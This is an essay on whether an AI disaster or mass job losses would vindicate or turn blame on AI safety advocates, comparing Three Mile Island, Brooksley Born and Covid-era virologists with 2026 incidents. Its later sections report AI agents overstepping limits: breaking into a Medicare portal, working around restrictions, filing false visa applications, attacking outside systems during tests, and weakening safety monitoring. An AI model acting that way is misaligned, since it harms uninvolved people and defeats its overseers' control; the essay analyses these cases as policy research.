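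Disclosing a conflict of interest may make a safety group less credible, since Barnes and colleagues found that accusations of such conflicts badly damage a claim. But they tested accusations by other people, and a group that volunteers the same facts may lose less credibility. Disclosure can also fail to protect the audience. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Those who disclosed this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Safety groups aren't paid for making alarming claims, so the comparison is loose, but the experiment suggests that publishing a list of donors doesn't replace letting outsiders check the research.

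The Engagious tests of messengers and framing suggest that safety groups would do better to build alliances than to defend effective altruism. Warnings from Amodei and other company heads did not sway conservatives, but people supported safety policies anyway. An advocate who needs Republican votes may therefore gain little by persuading anyone that Amodei is or isn't an effective altruist.

Miller and Reeves come closest to testing whether denial works. They found that political leaders do better when they accept responsibility than when they deflect it. Anthropic's founders are not politicians, and they have less to confess than a politician does after a disaster. But the finding is a reason to think they would do better to describe their history with the movement in a few plain sentences than to keep saying they don't belong to it.

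## Whether an AI disaster or mass job losses would vindicate safety advocates or turn blame on them

Safety groups have tried all these responses before any AI system has caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe would change how people hear them, but predictions differ on whether it would vindicate the groups or turn blame on them.

Optimists expect an AI disaster to vindicate safety advocates. They think that if an AI system does something terrible, the public will remember who warned of it, and legislators will take up bills that advocates have already written. Jack Clark seemed to expect something like this in his 2025 speech, when he told people to have policies ready for a public crisis. Polls somewhat support this prediction, since most Americans already say they are worried about AI.

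Pessimists expect the advocates to get the blame. After a disaster people look for whoever was nearest, and that is often safety researchers, who work at the AI companies, helped to found two of them, and test the most dangerous versions of new models. Critics could say that the people who best understood the danger built the technology anyway, or that they talked about extinction for years and missed the harm that came. Critics could also blame the warnings themselves. The alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested in 2025 that models might learn to misbehave partly from text about misbehaving AI, much of which safety researchers wrote. If Turner is right, there would be some evidence for that accusation.

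An AI disaster or mass job losses could vindicate some safety advocates and turn blame on others. After a disaster, the public might credit Stuart Russell, who doesn't sell AI, with foresight and blame Dario Amodei, whose company sells it.

### What disasters do to politics

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that makes the public and officials pay attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

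Disasters have varied a good deal in their effect on policy. Public outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock over federal oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland's explanation was that people could see the damage in Alaska but not at Three Mile Island, and that nuclear power already divided politicians sharply. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, says the effects of focusing events vary by time and field. These events create an opportunity for change but don't guarantee it.

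An AI disaster could resemble either case. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity would be as visible as an oil spill. An agent that reads files on a government server leaves nothing to photograph, so somebody has to explain to the public why that matters. AI is also becoming partisan, as nuclear power was by 1979. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 got plenty of attention and led to new bills within two days, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

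Attention also doesn't settle who gets the credit or the blame. Two other lines of research are more useful for that.

### Disliking the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people feel about someone who brings bad news. In the first, laboratory participants had a chance to win $2 in a random draw (Warren, 2019, *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*). The person who announced the result had no influence on it, but losers still found that person less likeable than winners did.

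In further experiments, participants disliked the messenger but not a bystander, and this dislike was different from ordinary annoyance at hearing something they disagreed with. It was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of chance events by supposing that someone nearby intended them. Consistent with this, participants who disliked the messenger more were also more likely to think the messenger had bad motives. When the researchers told participants that the messenger meant well, the dislike shrank.

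The last result matters most for AI safety because nearly every accusation since 2022 has been about motives. A public that has heard these accusations will be less ready to believe that the people explaining a disaster mean well. But the experiments involved small losses and measured liking, not blame, and nobody had warned the participants in advance. Someone who gave an unpopular warning that came true may get more respect than someone who only reads out a result.

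### Party and responsibility after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Officials at every level of government had failed in some way, so Americans had a real choice about whom to blame. In May 2006, Malhotra and Kuo tested what affects that judgement. According to START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, they surveyed 397 American adults online, drawn from across the country because the whole nation had formed opinions about the response. Respondents judged how far particular officials were to blame, and the researchers varied whether respondents also saw each official's party, job title or both.

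Seeing officials' parties led people to blame those of the opposite party, while information about the officials' responsibilities led to more principled judgements. In a second article from the same year, *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) reported that seeing the job titles changed Republicans' and Democrats' minds in the same direction and did not push them further apart.

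*Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that national politicians had some success in blaming Louisiana for the slow response to Hurricane Katrina, though how much depended on what people were already inclined to believe.

If an AI agent reached the internet and caused a disaster, few people could say whether the developer, an outside tester or a government office was supposed to stop it. For people who don't know, political party is the easiest guide to whom to blame, and Trump's allies have spent months telling Republicans that AI safety belongs to Democrats. Before anything goes wrong, advocates could easily publish a plain account of who can stop a release and who can only advise. A METR evaluator who had no power to delay a model would be much better off if the public already knew that.

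### Nuclear critics after Three Mile Island

Critics of nuclear power had warned of a serious accident for years before the one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. They included the Union of Concerned Scientists and three engineers who had resigned from General Electric in 1976 to campaign against the technology. In public, they mostly warned in general terms that reactors were less safe than the industry claimed, and they did not predict what would fail at Three Mile Island.

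In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that reactor operators might switch off the emergency cooling too early during a certain kind of leak. The company, which had designed the reactor at Three Mile Island, did not pass clear instructions on to its customers, and a year later the plant's operators made this mistake. When a presidential commission uncovered the memo after the accident, Dunn's warning could only show that the company should have known better.

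The accident helped the public critics a great deal. Tens of thousands of people marched in Washington that May, and support for nuclear power fell. Hardly anyone blamed the critics for the accident, since they had neither designed nor run the plant. They got less from Congress than they had hoped, and much of the industry's decline was due to cost, since orders for new reactors had been collapsing before the accident. Some environmentalists later blamed the anti-nuclear movement for the coal that power stations burned instead, so even vindicated critics may be blamed for the policy that follows.

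### Brooksley Born and the financial crisis

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, from 1996 to 1999. Banks were then trading huge quantities of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) in private deals that regulators could barely see. In May 1998, the commission published a list of questions about whether these deals needed more oversight.

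Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission Chairman Arthur Levitt objected publicly the same day. Rubin's deputy, Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board 25 years later, also opposed the idea. They argued that merely asking the question could unsettle the market. Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from acting, and in 2000, after she had left, it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

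In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue because it had used derivatives to guarantee mortgage investments that then lost their value. Born received a Profile in Courage award the next year and a seat on the commission that investigated the crisis. In 2010 Congress gave her old agency much of the authority she had wanted. Levitt acknowledged that Born had warned them and they had not listened.

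Born was vindicated about as fully as anyone can hope to be. She had named a particular product and a particular gap in the rules, the government had published her questions, her opponents had put their objections on record, and she had no stake in the trade. Her vindication still took ten years and did nothing to prevent the crisis. She may also get a little too much credit, because reckless mortgage lending did at least as much damage as derivatives, and she had not warned about that.

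### Virologists after Covid-19

Some virologists had predicted something very like Covid-19. In 2015, researchers at the University of North Carolina and colleagues, including Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, reported that they had built a virus using part of a bat coronavirus and that it could infect human airway cells. They publicly warned that related viruses in bats might cause an epidemic, a much more specific warning than any the nuclear critics had given.

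Coronavirus researchers got little credit for their warnings when a bat-related coronavirus broke out in Wuhan. People asked instead whether the research had caused the pandemic. Scientists and American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, so neither side has had to drop its accusation.

Peter Daszak, who ran a New York non-profit called EcoHealth Alliance that had passed American grants to the Wuhan institute, made matters worse. In February 2020 he organised a letter in *The Lancet* in which scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about the origin of the virus. The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure from Daszak only in June 2021. In January 2025 the American government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, and that May Trump ordered new limits on research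 that makes viruses more dangerous.

It is fair to criticise Daszak for the letter and to ask what the Wuhan laboratory was doing. But most virologists have never worked on coronaviruses, and blaming the profession was useful to governments that had handled the pandemic badly.

| | Nuclear critics | Brooksley Born | Virologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | General | Specific | Specific about the kind of virus |
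| Connection to the suspected cause | None | None | Some had collected or altered related viruses |
| Agreement about the cause | Strong | Fairly strong | None |
| Result | More supporters, modest legislation | Honours, and new rules after the crisis | Lost funding and new restrictions |

Being right was evidently not enough to protect people from blame. The virologists' warning was at least as good as Born's, but some of them were too closely connected to a possible cause and could not clear themselves. The nuclear critics fared well with vaguer warnings because nobody could suspect them of causing the meltdown. Three famous cases can't prove a rule, and many other people must have given warnings that came true and were forgotten.

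The AI safety field includes people in each of these positions. PauseAI's campaigners are most like the nuclear critics, and a regulator who published a specific concern could end up in Born's position. Anthropic builds the technology it warns about, as the virologists seemed to. Safety staff who raise concerns only inside their company risk ending up like Dunn.

### Who got the blame in 2026

As far as is known, the incidents of 2026 caused little damage, so they are only a weak test of either prediction. But they involved AI agents doing things their makers had not intended, which is close to what safety researchers had warned about.

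By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The best known was the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, explaining its failure in the safety researchers' own terms. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* reports that politicians from both parties also criticized the administration's limited response.

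The breach in Australia is the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

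OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email was sent.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, blamed OpenAI, saying it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese was right about the delay. OpenAI caused most of it, though his own officials added over a week. The government set up a taskforce, and Information Age judged that the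 incident had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. For safety advocates, this is close to what the optimists predicted, on a small scale.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American federal, state and local governments. In some cases Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it had submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

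Officials supplied some of the details Anthropic had left out. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police had received a false tip about a homicide.

The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials. One of its co-chairs was Emil Michael, who in September had attributed the push for AI safety to a dystopian ideology. The group accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It said every AI company must immediately report such incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement mentioned no penalty. In November, officials involved in the same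 effort discussed how to get critical industries to report cyberattacks by outsiders that used AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

Less than four weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, his officials were demanding something that safety advocates had wanted for years. They neither credited the advocates nor blamed effective altruists for Claude's behaviour, although Anthropic was the obvious target for that accusation.

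In practice, the blame went mostly to the company that ran the agent, usually for something it had done, such as reporting the incident late. This ordinary accountability might not hold after a disaster with many deaths, when the companies and the government would both have much more blame to deflect.

### Whether testing itself could take the blame

Some of these incidents happened because people were checking whether AI was dangerous. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Virologists do something similar when they alter a virus to learn how it might spread, so testers can face the same suspicion that their research caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

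In July, Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during pre-release security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safeguards had been inadequate and that the models had behaved recklessly, but also partly blamed the test setup.

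Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident that month. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, a Claude model tried to get harmful code into someone else's software, but the attempt did no real harm. The institute described some of the models' behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

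The institute could fairly have drawn more criticism, because, according to Anthropic, it had deliberately given the model internet access. Publishing an incident report within weeks and then tightening its security probably helped the institute. A tester who hid such an incident until a journalist found it would look much more like Daszak.

The incidents led Anthropic to pause outside security tests of unreleased models. It resumed them only after asking the testers to follow new rules, which seem sensible and which Anthropic began applying to itself as well. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. There is no public evidence that the July incident was the reason, but a company that wanted less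 scrutiny could now use the incident as a respectable excuse.

If a safety test causes serious harm, critics can truthfully say that the disaster would not have happened without safety research. Whether this is a good argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. A model that attacks strangers during a test might well have done the same a month later while working for a customer, with more copies running and fewer people watching. But the public would never see the harm that the test prevented.

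### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Job losses do not fit the usual warnings about catastrophe well. They would probably arrive gradually, so they would not be a focusing event. Most safety researchers have also not staked their reputations on predicting unemployment, so they could hardly claim to have been right if it came.

If mass job losses occurred, Amodei could point to his earlier warnings. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. He thought companies and politicians were hiding this from the public, and suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to help the people affected. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

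Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He answered a forecast about jobs with another accusation of self-interest, suggesting that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Yann LeCun sided with Huang. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied more usefully that his company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Both Huang and Lightcap would have had a harder time selling their products if people expected those products to cause mass unemployment, so neither was more disinterested than Amodei.

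The data from late 2026 don't yet support Amodei's larger number. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off in a normal month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above trend.

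Young workers, the group Amodei was most worried about, show more signs of trouble. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was responsible for a drop in hiring of young Canadians, because hiring had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

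Amodei's five-year forecast of job losses runs until May 2030, so it is too early to tell whether it is right. If it proves wrong, opponents will cite it against other warnings from the same people, including those about catastrophe.

### Whom workers blame for automation

People who lose work to machines often blame someone else. The political scientist Nicole Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, to score about 2,650 respondents on how easily computers might take over their occupations. Workers at higher risk were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after Wu allowed for education, income, party, ethnic prejudice and the amount of foreign competition in their industry. They did not differ significantly from other workers in their attitudes to companies moving jobs abroad, perhaps because 70% of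 everyone surveyed already disliked the practice.

Wu then looked only at people such as teachers, firefighters and waiters, whose work faces little competition from imports. The same pattern appeared, which makes it less likely that these workers were responding to harm from trade. This is still a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs at risk of automation. Automation was evidently not on people's minds, since only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

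Telling people about automation may not correct this. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) summarised three experiments by Baobao Zhang in which raising awareness of automation at work neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc explain in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that politicians attack offshoring more than automation because moving a factory abroad benefits an identifiable group of foreigners, whereas automation seems to benefit nobody in particular. Wu similarly noted that technology didn't suit a story about "us" and "them", and that no prominent politician had told such a story about it.

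AI may be easier to blame for job losses than the industrial robots and office software of 2016 were. It has identifiable winners, a handful of very rich executives who appear in the news. It also has data centres that people can protest outside, and voters turned most of them down in November. Companies have their own reason to blame AI, because "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

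If white-collar jobs disappear in large numbers, some of the anger will probably still go to immigrants and foreign workers, because politicians have directed it at them for decades. A good deal would go to AI companies. Amodei could expect little gratitude for warning that people would lose their jobs, since he sells the software that replaces them. Safety researchers outside the companies would mostly be bystanders. They might face the old complaint that they had distracted everyone with talk of extinction, although the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give it little support.

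### What would tip the balance

Whether advocates are vindicated or blamed probably depends most on their connection to the cause. They are most likely to be vindicated if a company causes the disaster by doing something they had publicly opposed and had no part in, such as releasing a model against an outside evaluator's advice, and least likely if the disaster starts in a safety test or at Anthropic. A disaster at Anthropic would be especially bad for the whole field, because few members of the public distinguish a company that advertises its concern for safety from the safety advocates who criticise it.

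The warning also has to be specific enough to check. Someone who warned that "AI could kill everyone" would get no credit for predicting a power cut, and opponents might even say that such limited damage proved the doomers wrong. A dated public statement that a certain kind of agent should not have access to a certain kind of system would be much harder to dismiss, particularly if a named official or executive had rejected it. Researchers bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily make such statements, which is a practical argument for protecting whistleblowers.

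After an AI disaster, investigators would have to agree on what happened. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, and the cause of an AI disaster could be even harder to establish, because the company responsible would hold most of the evidence and might not understand its own model's behaviour. OpenAI said in October that it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. While the cause is unknown, people can keep blaming whomever they already distrusted.

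Party politics will affect whom people blame. Under a Republican president who had called the danger a hoax, a disaster would embarrass the White House and give it a strong motive to blame someone else. Advocates would be safer if Republicans such as Missouri senator Josh Hawley had given the same warnings beforehand, because the warnings would then be harder to dismiss as the beliefs of a Californian cult.

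Of these conditions, advocates control disclosure most directly. If Coefficient Giving had funded the evaluator involved, or the evaluator's director had once worked at the company, they would want the public to have read about that tie on their own website years earlier. Daszak's fuller disclosure looked like a confession because *The Lancet* published it 16 months after the letter.
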